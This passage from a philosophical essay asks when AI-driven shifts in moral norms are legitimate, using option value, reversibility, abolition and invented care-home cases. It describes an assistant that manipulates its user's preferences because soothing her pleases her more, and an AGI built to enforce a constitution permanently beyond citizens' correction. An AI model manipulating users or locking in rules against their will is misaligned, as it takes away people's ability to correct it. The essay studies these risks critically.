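| Chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| The same, but reversal always feasible | 15 | 3 |
| The same as the third row, but the last chance doubled to 0.8 | 17.4 | 5.4 |
| The same as the third row, but people also undo a fifth of right norms | 10.5 | −1.5 |

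Perfecting the means of reversal adds only 0.3, while doubling the chance that someone wants to act adds 2.7, as does making sure that people notice every error. This ranking depends on the invented numbers, and a country that always saw its mistakes but could rarely correct them would do better to work on feasibility. But if there is no chance of noticing an error, wanting to act, or being able to act, the way back is worthless whatever the other numbers are. A government could guarantee the money for home care and still gain nothing if nobody would ever ask for it.

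People may have little desire to undo a norm even if their values haven't changed. Sunstein discusses an opinion by the American judge Stephen Breyer on a law that makes federal agencies study environmental effects before they act. Breyer thought that a study finished too late would do little good, partly because people have an instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". Officials who might have rejected a planned motorway will probably keep it once it is half built. People are similarly reluctant to undo a norm once they have arranged their houses, careers and pensions around it.

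More time helps, as long as the chance of correcting an error doesn't shrink. Suppose the norm lasts ten periods, with a fresh 18% chance (the product of the three probabilities) of correcting an error at the end of each. Leaving mistaken reversals aside, the way back is worth about 78, more than half of the 135 it would be worth if people corrected every error after the first period. If the chance halves each time because old skills and memories disappear, the way back is worth about 39.

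### Errors that prevent their own correction

The calculation also treats all errors as equally easy to correct, which may be too hopeful. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post about human extinction, explains why. Some people who doubt that humanity's future will be good still want to prevent extinction, because survivors could later decide to end civilisation but an extinct species couldn't bring itself back. The post replies that the inhabitants of a very bad future would be among the least likely to reflect carefully and agree to end their civilisation, because if they could, their world would probably not have become so bad. It also quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz making the same point about space colonisation, where the futures that most need to change course are those under indifferent or malicious control.

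The same correlation can reduce the value of the way back to an old norm. Suppose the 0.3 chance of error consists of a 0.2 chance of a mild error, with a loss of 20 a period, and a 0.1 chance of a severe one, with a loss of 110. The expected loss is still 15. Suppose also that people correct 27% of mild errors and no severe ones, perhaps because part of the severe error is that they no longer notice what old people lose. They still correct 18% of errors overall, but the way back is worth 0.27 × 4, or about 1.1, instead of 2.7. The average rate of correction can therefore look reassuring even when the worst errors are never corrected.

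### When people undo the right norm

People can also undo a norm that is right. In the example, doing so after the first period loses 30 in the second. The norm is right with probability 0.7, so the expected loss from mistaken reversals is 21 times the chance that people undo a right norm. If that chance is 0.2, the expected loss is 4.2, which is more than the 2.7 gained from correcting errors. The way back is then worth −1.5, and the country would do better with a permanent norm. The gain and the loss are equal when the chance is about 13%.

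This doesn't contradict Fisher's proof, because his decision maker always uses new information well. A society may instead panic over one scandal in a care home, or follow a campaign by people who would profit from home care. Strengthening its wish to go back without improving its judgement can therefore do harm. If a wave of nostalgia raised the last probability from 0.4 to 0.8, it would add 2.7. But if it also raised the probability of undoing a right norm from 0.2 to 0.4, it would subtract 4.2.

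Sunstein allows for cases like this under the name "precommitment value". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to choose badly when he heard the Sirens, and a constitution similarly removes some options from later majorities. A country might reasonably want some of its norms, such as the rejection of slavery, to be very hard to reverse. This is easier to justify for norms that have survived long criticism than for a ten-year-old norm, because they are less likely to be wrong. If the chance that the norm is right is 99% and there are the same three chances of correction, the way back is worth only 0.09, and a 0.3% chance of a mistaken reversal is enough to cancel it.

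### The person who learns and the person who changes

The authorities who preserve the redwood forest will know more next year but want the same things. Given evidence of an error, they would recognise it and want to correct it, so the second and third chances would both be 1. These chances are lower for a norm because changing a norm also changes the people who would have to notice the error and want to correct it. Ullmann-Margalit suggests in *Big Decisions* that decision theory resembles Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large. Choosing a society's future values may be too large a decision for the theory.

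Fisher's proof that option value can't be negative depends on the same *B* appearing in both halves of the formula. If people in the second period choose by a different standard, their choice may be worse, as measured by *B*, than one made today, however much they have learnt.

In *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998) observe that earlier work on option value ignored the possibility that later generations might value nature differently. In their model, a society uses up a fixed stock of a resource, and at some random date its enjoyment of that resource rises or falls by a set proportion. If people value the resource only for consuming it, as with oil, and the possible rise and fall balance out on average, the best policy is the same as if tastes would never change. So uncertainty about future values is not enough by itself to justify keeping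 more of an option open.

But the random change in their model happens whatever the present generation does, whereas in the invented country the shift itself changes how people judge it. Suppose citizens in year zero think there is a 10% chance that care homes are right as a general rule, and by year ten the same citizens think there is a 95% chance. In the two-period example, the value of a perfect way back is 50 times the chance of error, so it falls from 45 to 2.5. By the time the country has to pay to keep the way back open, hardly anyone thinks it is worth much.

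The later citizens' approval is evidence that the norm is right only if they were more likely to approve of a right norm than a wrong one. They may have learnt something about ethics, as the son may have done when he watched his mother stop falling. But if the assistants would have persuaded 95% of people either way, an observer who began with a 0.7 chance that the norm was right should still give it 0.7 after seeing them persuaded. Option value depends on how much more likely people are to approve of a right norm than a wrong one, and we can't learn that from the number who approve.

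### Losses that the numbers leave out

In *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, Aldred (2012) criticises economists who use option value to justify precaution, which means acting against a serious threat before the evidence is complete. He argues that they misrepresent both uncertainty and irreversibility. In his alternative, he assumes Keynesian uncertainty, in which people have no good basis for giving outcomes numerical probabilities, and treats irreversible losses as ones that no common scale can measure.

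Aldred writes about climate policy, but both complaints also apply to the invented example. Nobody has a record of similar norm shifts from which to calculate the 0.7 chance that this one is right. If the chance were 0.6, the permanent norm would be worth −4 instead of 12. The example still shows how the parts of the problem fit together, such as why a way back that nobody would use is worth nothing, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend.

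Sunstein's account explains the other complaint. Since "irreversible" would cover every loss if it meant only that time runs one way, he identifies two narrower meanings in environmental debates. One is the loss of flexibility, which option value measures. The other is the loss of something distinctive that nothing else can replace, such as a species of tiger. In his view, someone who regarded the tigers as equivalent to a sum of money would have misunderstood what was lost. He doesn't claim that such things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them off against money and safety all the time.

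A father's missed chance to die in the room where he was married may be a loss of this second sort. The −50 might include it, but only by adding it to medication errors and hours of strain. Keeping the option of home care doesn't replace it either, because a later reversal would give that kind of death to other people. The old norm also caused losses that can't be replaced. A daughter who spent her thirties nursing two parents can't have those years back, and a country that waited for better evidence would have caused more such losses. Sunstein makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions is often unrecoverable too, and says that one has to compare irreversible losses on all sides.

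Totals also don't show who gains and who loses. The +30 of a right norm might be +45 for families and −15 for their parents, and the −50 of a wrong one might be +20 for families and −70 for parents. Families would then gain from the error that they have to notice and want to undo. Even a perfect way back would do nothing for the parents of the first period, many of whom would die before anyone corrected the mistake.

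The cost of keeping the option open may also fall mostly on those who can least afford it, as Sunstein warns. The cheapest way for the invented country to keep the skills of home care alive is to rely on the fifth of families who never gave it up. Those families would lose wages and sleep to preserve a choice that everyone else might one day want.

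## Cases in which the three senses disagree

In the option-value example, reversibility had no value unless people could undo a wrong norm, could notice that it was wrong and wanted to act. Legitimacy need not work the same way, so an influence might be legitimate without leaving all three conditions in place. Of the six cases below, only abolition is historical.

| Case | Could some agent restore the old norm? | Could the people reconsider and go back? | Do people want to go back? | Likely verdict on the change |
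|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A country abolishes slavery | Yes | Yes | Almost nobody | Legitimate |
| 2. A ruler makes the public content with a new norm and keeps the setting that would undo it | Yes | No | No | Illegitimate |
| 3. An AI system enforces a rule that citizens understand, oppose and cannot repeal | No | No | Yes | Illegitimate |
| 4. After long open debate, a community breaks up a shared estate that nobody can reassemble | No | No | Yes | Legitimate |
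| 5. People long for an old norm that nobody can now describe or defend | No | No | Yes | Depends on how they lost it |
| 6. Somebody presses a button that makes everyone peaceful | Yes | Yes | No | Divided |

In the third column, capacity counts as retained only if people could bring the old norm back if they decided to. The fourth column covers what people want now. The verdicts are guesses about what most people would say, and some readers will disagree with one or two of them.

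### Abolition

A state can undo abolition, as France did. The revolutionary Convention outlawed slavery in the colonies in 1794, and Napoleon signed laws reversing this in 1802. According to *Remembering that Napoleon reinstated slavery* (2021), an article by the German broadcaster DW, France is the only country to have brought slavery back after outlawing it, and about 300,000 people were affected. France did not abolish slavery for good until 1848.

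*The 1802 Expedition to Saint-Domingue (Haiti) and the Louisiana Purchase*, a history page from the French national library (BnF), describes the law's effects more precisely. The law of 20 May 1802 maintained slavery in Martinique, which Britain had occupied, and in Réunion, where planters had refused to apply the abolition. It left open a return to slavery elsewhere, and in Guadeloupe slavery gradually returned. Napoleon had sent about 40,000 sailors and soldiers to retake control of Saint-Domingue. The events in Guadeloupe convinced many black plantation workers in Saint-Domingue that they would lose their freedom too. They rebelled, the expedition failed, and the colony declared independence as Haiti in 1804.

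This history shows that a state can reverse a law and, with enough force, a practice. It is weaker evidence that a norm can be reversed, because enslaved people had never approved of slavery, and in Réunion the law of 1794 had not even changed the practice. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* contrasts laws, which legislators can change quickly and on purpose, with implicit norms, which usually resist deliberate change. A modern parliament could repeal its ban on slavery in a week, but getting most people to approve of slavery again would probably take generations. The "yes" in the table therefore assumes a long time limit.

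It also assumes a generous limit on cost, since only a ruthless state could restore slavery. If the suffering of the enslaved counts as a cost, abolition is irreversible at any acceptable cost. A condition that required causal reversibility would then condemn abolition because undoing it would be so cruel. *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität* (Andrae 2017), a German study of reversibility in democracies, suggests a different limit, under which costs are prohibitive only if they deter a whole society from an alternative it would prefer. Modern societies don't prefer slavery, so by this test the costs of restoring it are not prohibitive. But the test considers society as a whole, and costs that fall on a minority may not deter the majority.

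Making legitimacy depend on people still wanting the old norm causes more serious problems. In 1802, conservative colonists blamed abolition for the decline of colonial trade and wanted slavery back, whereas today hardly anyone does. By that standard, abolition would have been more legitimate in 1802 than it is now, and a campaign that persuaded a few thousand people to support slavery could make abolition legitimate again. Someone might accept this and call abolition illegitimate but right, as Ammann might say of the button in case 6. But Ammann objects to the button because people could not direct the change, whereas the only objection to abolition would be that people had come to agree with it.

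Asking what people would want after careful reflection doesn't help, since reflection is unlikely to increase support for slavery. Counting the wishes of former slaveholders would meet the condition that someone wants to undo abolition, but then almost any norm shift would meet it, because somebody had wanted to keep the old norm.

Requiring instead only that a wish to go back could arise is too weak, because nearly any wish could arise from some cause. The ruler's subjects in case 2 would want the old norm tomorrow if he changed the setting. To exclude that, the wish must be able to arise from people's own reconsideration, so that if there were good reasons to return, people could come across them, weigh them and be persuaded. This is the same as retained capacity without the power to act. Abolition meets this requirement as long as people can still learn what slavery's defenders argued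 and judge those arguments for themselves, even if nobody finds them tempting.

### The ruler who could undo it

Suppose a ruler has used the country's assistants to make everyone content with care homes, and could use them to bring back the old norm of home care within a year. This change is more causally reversible than the one in the invented country of earlier sections, where restoring home care would take money and luck. Yet most people would think the ruler had wronged his subjects, even though they are all content.

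In the ruler's country, nobody wants to return to home care, but this doesn't show that people are free to. *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (Pettit 2009), a lecture in political philosophy, helps to explain why. Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if it stops her doing something she wants to do. Isaiah Berlin replied that a prisoner could then free himself by ceasing to want to leave: "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free." Berlin concluded that freedom requires every relevant option to be open, including options that nobody tries to take.

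Pettit goes further, arguing that freedom also requires that nobody be able to close the doors at will. If it were enough that a doorkeeper keeps them open because he likes you, you could become free by flattering him, which is absurd.

The lecture puts the disagreement in terms of probabilities. Let *A* be keeping the new norm, *B* be returning to the old one, and *P*(Int if *B*) be the probability that the ruler would interfere if people chose *B*. On Hobbes's view, people are more likely to be free the lower this sum is:

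*P*(*A*)*P*(Int if *A*) + *P*(*B*)*P*(Int if *B*).

Suppose the ruler would never interfere with *A* but would block *B* nine times in ten (the figures are invented). If contented people never choose *B*, the total probability of interference is 0, and by Hobbes's measure nothing is wrong. Berlin would object to the 0.9, because he requires the probability of interference to be low for each option separately. Now suppose the ruler is kind and would change the setting for anyone who asked. This meets Berlin's requirement but not Pettit's, because Pettit also considers what would happen if the ruler turned hostile.

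These arguments are about freedom to choose, but the ruler has interfered at an earlier stage. He controls whether people can change a norm, and he has also made sure that nobody will ask to change it, so even his kindness is of little use to them.

An elected government that could restore home care with a subsidy has means that no family has, but voters can tell it to use them and remove it if it refuses. Causal reversibility does not distinguish such a government from an agent that voters cannot direct or remove. It requires only that some agent be able to restore the norm, even if that agent is the one whose influence is in question.

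### Two cases with the same answers

The rule in case 3 relies on a mechanism that MacAskill describes in his essay for Forethought. A dominant power could write a constitution and build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. The military and police machines would obey the constitution and refer doubtful cases to this AGI. The builders would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

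To continue the invented example, suppose one generation approved of care homes so strongly that it had such a system ban home care permanently. Its grandchildren have studied the question, debated it freely and concluded that the ban is wrong. Hardly anyone approves of the ban now, so it is no longer a norm in the strict sense, but it still binds them. Milder versions of this already occur. *Reversibility and Democracy* (2025) recalls that after Greek voters chose a left-wing government in 2015, the German finance minister said elections could not be allowed to change a member state's economic programme. The paper calls the remark undemocratic in spirit.

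In case 4, a village has held its woods and fields in common for centuries, and the villagers think it wrong for any family to own a piece of them. They discuss the matter for twelve years, with opponents speaking as often as they like. Most come to think that families should own their land, so they divide the estate. Some families sell to outsiders, who build houses and cut down the woods. Later, many villagers miss common ownership, but nobody can restore the estate.

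In both cases, nobody can restore the old norm and many people want to. The villagers made the choice themselves, whereas the grandchildren inherited theirs, but this probably doesn't fully explain the different verdicts. Suppose the people who set up the enforcing system had also debated for twelve years, and then regretted it. Most of us would probably still object that their later judgement has no effect on a matter that binds them every day. Now suppose that a steward had divided the village's land overnight, without asking anyone. The villagers' freedom to deal with the results afterwards would not excuse him. So it matters both that people could influence the change and that they can respond to it later. The first concerns how the change happened, like the steering in Ammann's account, and only the second could be part of a reversibility condition.

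The villagers can buy a meadow and hold it in common, compensate the families who lost most, or decide differently when somebody proposes to sell the river bank. Andrae notes that a restored state need not be identical to the original if it is equally useful. A city can't recover a listed railway station it has demolished, but it can build a faithful copy. The grandchildren under the AI's rule can't restore home care, allow a substitute for it or stop enforcing the ban.

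The same book distinguishes revisable decisions from reversible ones. A decision is revisable if people can decide the matter again later, and reversible if they can undo its consequences. Neither implies the other. A parliament can, for example, repeal a law without undoing the law's effects. For Andrae, revisability is in principle necessary for majority rule to be legitimate, because a minority that becomes the majority must be able to change what the old majority decided. The book also sets out to defend the thesis that reversible consequences give a majority decision higher democratic quality. On that view, the village's decision was legitimate but of lower democratic quality than one it could have undone.

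Requiring that the consequences of every decision be fully reversible would rule out governing, which is a good reason not to make this a strict requirement. Closa, who writes about secession, describes a "democratic reversibility paradox" that affects every democratic decision, because decisions always change reality in some way.

The villagers who voted against the division still have a complaint, because they have lost the chance to reverse it later, which usually helps losers accept a decision. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition* (2015) offers them a different reason to accept it, arguing that citizens can consistently, and for good moral reasons, keep to democratic procedures that produce outcomes they think unjust. The argument assumes that everyone's input counts equally and that people have adequate ways to dissent, such as the right to demonstrate. The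 villagers had both. The verdict would be less secure if they had divided the land by a single vote after a month's discussion.

Children born after the sale had no vote on it. The philosopher Axel Gosseries holds that the demands of democratic legitimacy cannot be met between present and future people, because future people can't authorise what we decide now. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, doubts that authorisation is necessary and argues that people can sometimes legitimately represent others who never authorised them. If Gosseries is right, the same problem affects nearly every lasting decision, including abolition, so it can't explain why the village seems different from the country under the AI's rule. The village differs in that its children can do something about what they inherit.

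### Longing and the button

In case 5, people in a city feel that neighbours once owed one another more than they do now. They miss the old duty, but nobody can say what it was, when it applied or why it mattered. This case gets the same answers in the table as the village and the AI's rule. Causal reversibility fails because it requires a stated earlier norm, and nobody can state this one.

People can still have a norm that they can't describe. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* defines implicit norms as ones that people follow without deliberating but can't put precisely into words. The city's grandparents may never have been able to describe their duty. It existed in their practice, so it could disappear without anybody hiding or destroying a record. If that is what happened, most people would regret the loss without blaming anyone, but they would blame a government that had scattered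 the old neighbourhoods to break the habit. The longing is equally strong in both cases, so it can't explain why people judge them differently.

Such a wish may also make people easier to mislead. Someone could describe a duty that suits his own purposes and tell them their grandparents lived by it. Since nobody remembers enough to contradict him, they might adopt a new norm believing they were recovering an old one.

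The button in case 6 gets the same answers as abolition if a second press would undo it and people keep every argument about war and the freedom to act on those arguments. Whether they would keep that freedom depends on what the button does. If it only removed the pleasure of fighting, people could still see a reason to resist an invader and act on it. If it removed the ability to fight, they would lose an ability that the former slaves of Saint-Domingue needed in 1802.

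Even in the gentler version, Ammann would call the change illegitimate, while other people would press the button at once. A great many people brought about abolition through revolt, argument and legislation, though plenty of slaveholders gave way only to force. With the button, the person who presses it is the only one who takes part. No reversibility condition could distinguish these two cases, but that isn't a flaw if the condition is meant to be necessary and not sufficient.

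One reader offered Ammann the example of a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might approve of crossing it both beforehand and afterward, although she couldn't correct her course on the way. The reader thought a change of values like this could be acceptable without being legitimate. Ammann found the example somewhat persuasive but doubted that everyone has a single better-informed self whose approval would settle the matter. She still insists on legitimacy because she expects worse outcomes if we give it up. The example is more convincing for someone who chose to step onto the bridge, and nobody asks the people whom the button changes.

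### Five conditions

A necessary condition fails if it rules out a legitimate change. Letting an illegitimate change through is a lesser fault, because another requirement may rule it out, but a condition that lets most illegitimate changes through is of little use. The table tests five candidates against the four cases with fairly clear verdicts.

| What must hold for the change to be legitimate | Legitimate cases it rules out | Illegitimate cases it lets through |
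|---|---|---|
| Some agent could restore the old norm | The estate | The ruler |
| The people could reconsider and go back | The estate | None |
| People want to go back | Abolition | The AI's rule |
| All three | Abolition and the estate | None |
| At least one of the three | None | The ruler and the AI's rule |

Requiring a moral change to be reversible in all three senses inherits the faults of each. It would also give anyone who wanted to change a norm properly a reason to keep some people unconvinced. Requiring at least one sense avoids condemning any legitimate change, but a ruler could meet that requirement just by keeping a way to restore the old norm, and a regime could meet it just by leaving people free to be unhappy with its rules.

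Retained capacity comes closest. It is wrong only in the estate case, because the demanding sense of capacity used so far includes the power to bring the old norm back.

### What people must still be able to change

If retained capacity includes the power to restore the earlier norm, then people who have it can undo the change themselves, so the change is causally reversible. This rules out the two of the eight yes/no combinations that have retained capacity without causal reversibility. Causal reversibility does not imply retained capacity, as the case of the ruler shows.

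If retained capacity requires only the power to respond, the estate case passes, since the villagers can still change what they do in light of what they now think. Abolition also passes more clearly, because a society can be open to argument about slavery without keeping the means to enslave anyone. It therefore no longer matters how difficult it would be to restore slavery. The cases of the ruler's subjects and the grandchildren under the AI's rule still fail.

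In this looser sense, none of the three implies another, and all eight combinations are possible. For example, once the last villager who misses the estate has died, the village has the capacity to respond but no way back and no wish for one. If people long for home care in a country whose ruler could restore it by decree but punishes anyone who mentions it, the country has a way back and a wish for one but no capacity to respond. Citizens whose designers made them content and kept no setting for reversing this have none of the three.

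The looser sense still requires some power to change what happens. The grandchildren could debate the ban well and apologise to parents who had wanted to stay at home, but as long as the ban binds them, their conclusions don't affect anyone's care. At a minimum, people who change their minds must be able to stop imposing the new norm. They should also be able to do something for those it has harmed, although how much is harder to say.

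Some cases meet the minimum but still leave a heavy burden. Andrae uses nuclear power as an example of strictly irreversible consequences. A country can give it up and switch to renewable energy, but somebody will have to look after the waste for ten thousand years. The country can respond to its mistake but can't end the consequences. Whether being able to respond is enough may depend on who looks after the waste, since the people who had the cheap electricity will be dead for nearly all of that time.

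For most moral norms the two senses of capacity will agree, because people who can reconsider a norm together and act on the result can usually restore it. The two senses disagree when the norm depended on something since lost, such as land or a skill that nobody practises any more. By year thirty, home care may be impossible to restore for this reason. Families who regretted its loss could still insist on smaller care homes near where they live, visiting at any hour, and letting residents bring their own beds.

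## Should the condition require retained capacity?

Of the three senses, retained capacity best matched common verdicts on the test cases, provided it means being able to reconsider a norm and respond, but not necessarily to restore the old one. But those verdicts are guesses, and most of the cases are invented, so someone who doesn't share the verdicts needs another reason to accept the condition, such as the following argument.

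1. Anyone who shifts a society's norms may be wrong about which norm is better.
2. Influence that changes people's norms must be justifiable to those people, both as they are now and as they will be after the change, and to those who grow up under the new norm.
3. Their approval afterwards cannot justify the influence by itself.
4. Neither can a means of undoing the change that is in someone else's hands.
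5. So the influence must leave the people themselves able to reconsider the norm and respond to what they conclude.

As written, 5 doesn't follow. Premises 3 and 4 rule out two ways of justifying an influence, but there may be others, such as having given people honest reasons at the time. The argument needs a further premise about people who later decide that the change was a mistake. By premise 1 they may be right, and by premise 2 somebody owes them a justification. Hearing that their parents received honest reasons may persuade them that nobody is to blame, but they still have to live with the mistake. If a justification to them must include some way for their objection to have an effect, 5 follows.

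### Who would reject which premise

A church that regards its teaching as revealed may deny premise 1, at least for that teaching. A relativist who thinks a norm is right whenever a society approves of it would also deny the premise, because changing what people approve of would change what is right. But that relativist has to say that opponents of slavery were wrong until they persuaded the majority.

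Premise 2 resembles the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People who think only results matter will deny the premise. Others may think it too weak. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, complains that MacAskill and the movement around him presume to act as humanity's partial legislator without authority or consent from living or future people. Nobody can obtain the consent of people who don't exist yet, so premise 2 requires only a justification that one could offer them.

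One could deny premise 3 by holding that a person's current values are the only standard she has. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does, so it soothes her, and she ends up content with unhealthy food. If only Alice's final preferences count, nothing has gone wrong. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Premise 3 still gives Alice's approval some weight, so Kanwal and Tran, who combine a test of later approval with limits on manipulation, could accept it.

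Premise 4 is too strong. A patient under anaesthetic can't wake herself, but she can reasonably leave that to the anaesthetist. She agreed to it, she can complain afterwards, and a medical board can remove his licence. Without these safeguards, he would have the same power over her as the ruler had over his subjects when he kept the setting that could undo their contentment. The premise should therefore apply only to means of reversal held by someone the people cannot instruct or remove. With that correction, an elected government's power to fund home care counts as the people's own.

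### Keeping revisability fixed

The condition keeps one thing fixed while everything else may change, so it can look like another kind of lock-in. MacAskill accepts something like this. In what he calls the lock-in paradox, people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes a state of society on track for a very good future without having settled what that future is. Such a society might keep its options open, have people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

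A rule about how norms may change leaves much more open than a rule about which norm to have, and people can even change the procedures for changing norms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, describe democracy as a "meta-institution" because it includes procedures for changing other institutions as well as its own voting systems and constitution. The German constitution forbids amendments to certain basic principles, but its last article provides for the whole constitution to be replaced by one that the German people freely adopt.

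A society may not use its freedom to abolish the freedom of everyone who comes later. Mill similarly argued that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. This is a real loss for a people who sincerely want to put their faith beyond doubt for ever. They may believe it as firmly as they like, but the condition stops them from making their grandchildren unable to question it.

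The condition is difficult in practice because somebody has to enforce it. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to MacAskill in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that a central power strong enough to promote long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might itself cause values to stop changing. He expects competition to make values converge eventually, but thinks central regulators would make this happen much faster. Goldstein and Salib add that lock-in by AI depends on a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. They argue that elections, separated powers and individual rights are designed to prevent one, and that MacAskill and others who worry about the far future pay too little attention to these safeguards. Schliesser makes a similar complaint in an earlier post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part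 3* (2022), saying that anyone who values cultural diversity should think about the practices and institutions that prevent empire.

The invented country should therefore not set up a ministry to decide which abandoned norms the assistants must present sympathetically. The ministry would soon have more influence over norms than any company. Tomašev and colleagues model a related danger in an extension where developers build one central set of values into everybody's assistant, and distinct groups become more alike even if they have little influence on one another. It would be safer to rely on rival companies, universities, churches and courts that don't answer to one another. They would protect the capacity to reconsider norms less evenly than a good ministry would, but a bad government would find them harder to take over.

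### Options that ought to be unthinkable

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams argued that a person's moral outlook may make some actions unthinkable for him, so that he won't even consider them. For example, a mother who carefully weighs whether to sell her daughter has already gone wrong, even if she decides against it. Similarly, a society that held an inquiry every ten years into restoring slavery might be worse than one in which the idea never came up. If so, losing the ability to reconsider a norm can be a moral achievement.

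The condition requires only that people can still learn what slaveholders argued, not that anyone treat slavery as an option. A historian can explain those arguments without considering owning slaves.

A refusal to consider something can also come from reasons or replace them. In a later essay, *Moral Incapacity* (1993), Williams treated "I can't do that" as something a person may conclude by deliberating, so it expresses what she cares about. MacAskill raises a contrasting possibility in his Forethought essay on path-dependence. If people become able to edit their own minds, their communities may press them to adopt "unshakeable abhorrence" of views regarded as racist, communist or otherwise unacceptable. Someone who detests communism for good reasons can notice when her neighbours start calling harmless things communist, such as a request for higher wages, but someone who has installed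 the abhorrence may be unable to make that distinction.

Societies have also been wrong about what ought to be unthinkable. When Gallup asked Americans in 1958 about marriage between black and white people, 4% approved and 94% disapproved. If those who disapproved had been able to make their disapproval permanent, many would have thought they were protecting decency.

Williams's point still affects how a society should use its capacity. Public debate about whether some group deserves rights can harm the group's members even if they are sure to win. People can leave a long-tested norm off the agenda for generations, as long as they could put it back on.

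### Communities that do not value revision

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court heard the case of three Amish fathers who had each been fined five dollars for keeping their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school, which state law required until 16. The Amish objected that high school taught competition and worldly success at the age when children were forming their attachment to the community. The court sided with the parents. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, thought the children should be asked, since a boy might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer".

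The political theorist William Galston distinguishes a liberalism that values autonomy from one that values diversity. He argues that a state takes sides when it urges everyone to examine their way of life, because some good lives rest on faith or habit. A condition that required revisability for all legitimate influence might take sides in the same way.

The model built by Tomašev and colleagues gives some support to this worry. They consider two groups whose own circumstances suit opposite values, +1 and −1. Experience pulls each group towards its own value with strength *w*, and contact pulls the groups towards each other with strength *s*. At rest, the first group's value *V* satisfies *w*(1 − *V*) = 2*sV*, so

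*V* = *w*/(*w* + 2*s*).

Each group keeps a third of its distinctness if the two strengths are equal, and a ninth if contact is four times as strong. A rule that forced traditional communities into constant contact with everyone else could therefore leave fewer ways of life to choose between. However, the model treats all contact as a pull towards the average, whether people are exchanging good reasons or copying each other.

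The condition applies to those who influence a community's norms, and it doesn't require the community to doubt those norms. It would protect the Amish against a school system that left their children unable to live as Amish. It would also apply to Amish elders who introduced a stricter norm and made it impossible to question. On that point Galston is closer to the condition than he may seem, because his requirements for a meaningful right to leave a community, in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), are close to what retained capacity demands for an individual. He requires that people know of alternatives, can assess them, have not been brainwashed, and can take part in some other way of life.

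A stricter critic would reject even these. Schliesser quotes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks our basic interest is in "not being forced to embrace, or become implicated, in ends we find repugnant", rather than in being able to choose our ends. On this view, a community may bring up its children without any thought of alternatives, as long as it doesn't make people act against their consciences.

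But this standard doesn't cover an influence that changes conscience itself. If a daughter once found it repugnant to send her father away, but the assistants have taught her to find it natural, she no longer acts against her conscience by doing it. If she may have been wronged, her interests must include some ability to question her present conscience. Kukathas could reply that something always shapes people's consciences, and that the alternative is a state that supervises them. That is a good argument against letting a state enforce the condition, but companies and churches can still hold themselves to it.

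### People whom the new norm protects

In 1979, Sweden became the first country to ban hitting children. If Swedish adults keep the ability to reconsider this norm, children bear the risk. The same is true of many norms that protect people with little power, and those people are unlikely to find it reassuring that the rest of society can still change its mind.

The condition applies to reversals as well as to the original change. A return to slavery would take away the enslaved people's freedom to reconsider anything, so the condition rules it out. The looser sense of retained capacity doesn't require reversal to be easy. A country can require large majorities to remove a constitutional protection while leaving everyone free to argue that the protection is mistaken.

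People also sometimes need protection from a norm that is meant to protect them. For much of the twentieth century, many countries placed disabled people in large institutions, partly in the belief that this was safest for them. Some of the most effective critics were people who had lived in the institutions. The care-home norm in the invented country is likewise meant to keep frail parents safe, and they may be the first to learn when it fails to.

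These replies work less well for children, who take little part in reconsidering any norm. Adults could go back to hitting children without excluding anyone who took part before. The condition would permit that, so anyone who wants to rule it out needs a separate principle about what adults owe children.

### Societies that never had the capacity

Many societies were closed to argument about their norms long before anyone tried to change them. Requiring a fixed minimum capacity to reconsider norms rules out any influence that leaves such a society below the minimum, even if it makes the society more open. Forbidding only reductions in that capacity permits influence that leaves the society just as closed as before.

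The invented cases below score a society's ability to reconsider a norm from 0 to 10, with 6 as the minimum.

| Influence | Without it | With it | Must not lower the score | Must end at 6 or more | Must do one or the other: raise the score or end at 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign radio station argues for girls' schooling in a country that jails dissenters | 2 | 4 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
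| The government there replaces one unquestionable norm with another | 2 | 2 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Assistants slightly narrow the debate about home care in an open country | 9 | 7 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Assistants almost end that debate | 9 | 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last column gives the most plausible results. It allows the radio station to help a closed society without having to transform it, and it doesn't rule out every small loss in an open one. The score is compared with what it would have been without the influence.

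The combined rule has its own weaknesses. A government could raise the score from 2 to 2.1 and claim to have complied, so the rule should require the largest improvement that those responsible could reasonably bring about. If four companies each lower the score by 1, taking it from 9 to 5, only the last one breaks the rule, although it did no more harm than the others. Companies that influence the same norm at the same time would therefore have to share responsibility for the total loss. A single score also hides which part of the capacity is missing, since averaging would let a country's excellent libraries offset its harsh secret police.

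### Influence that prevents change

So far the condition applies only to influence that shifts a norm. An assistant that kept everyone's norms the same would therefore escape it, even if it completely prevented people from reconsidering those norms. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* treats blocking legitimate change as a problem too.

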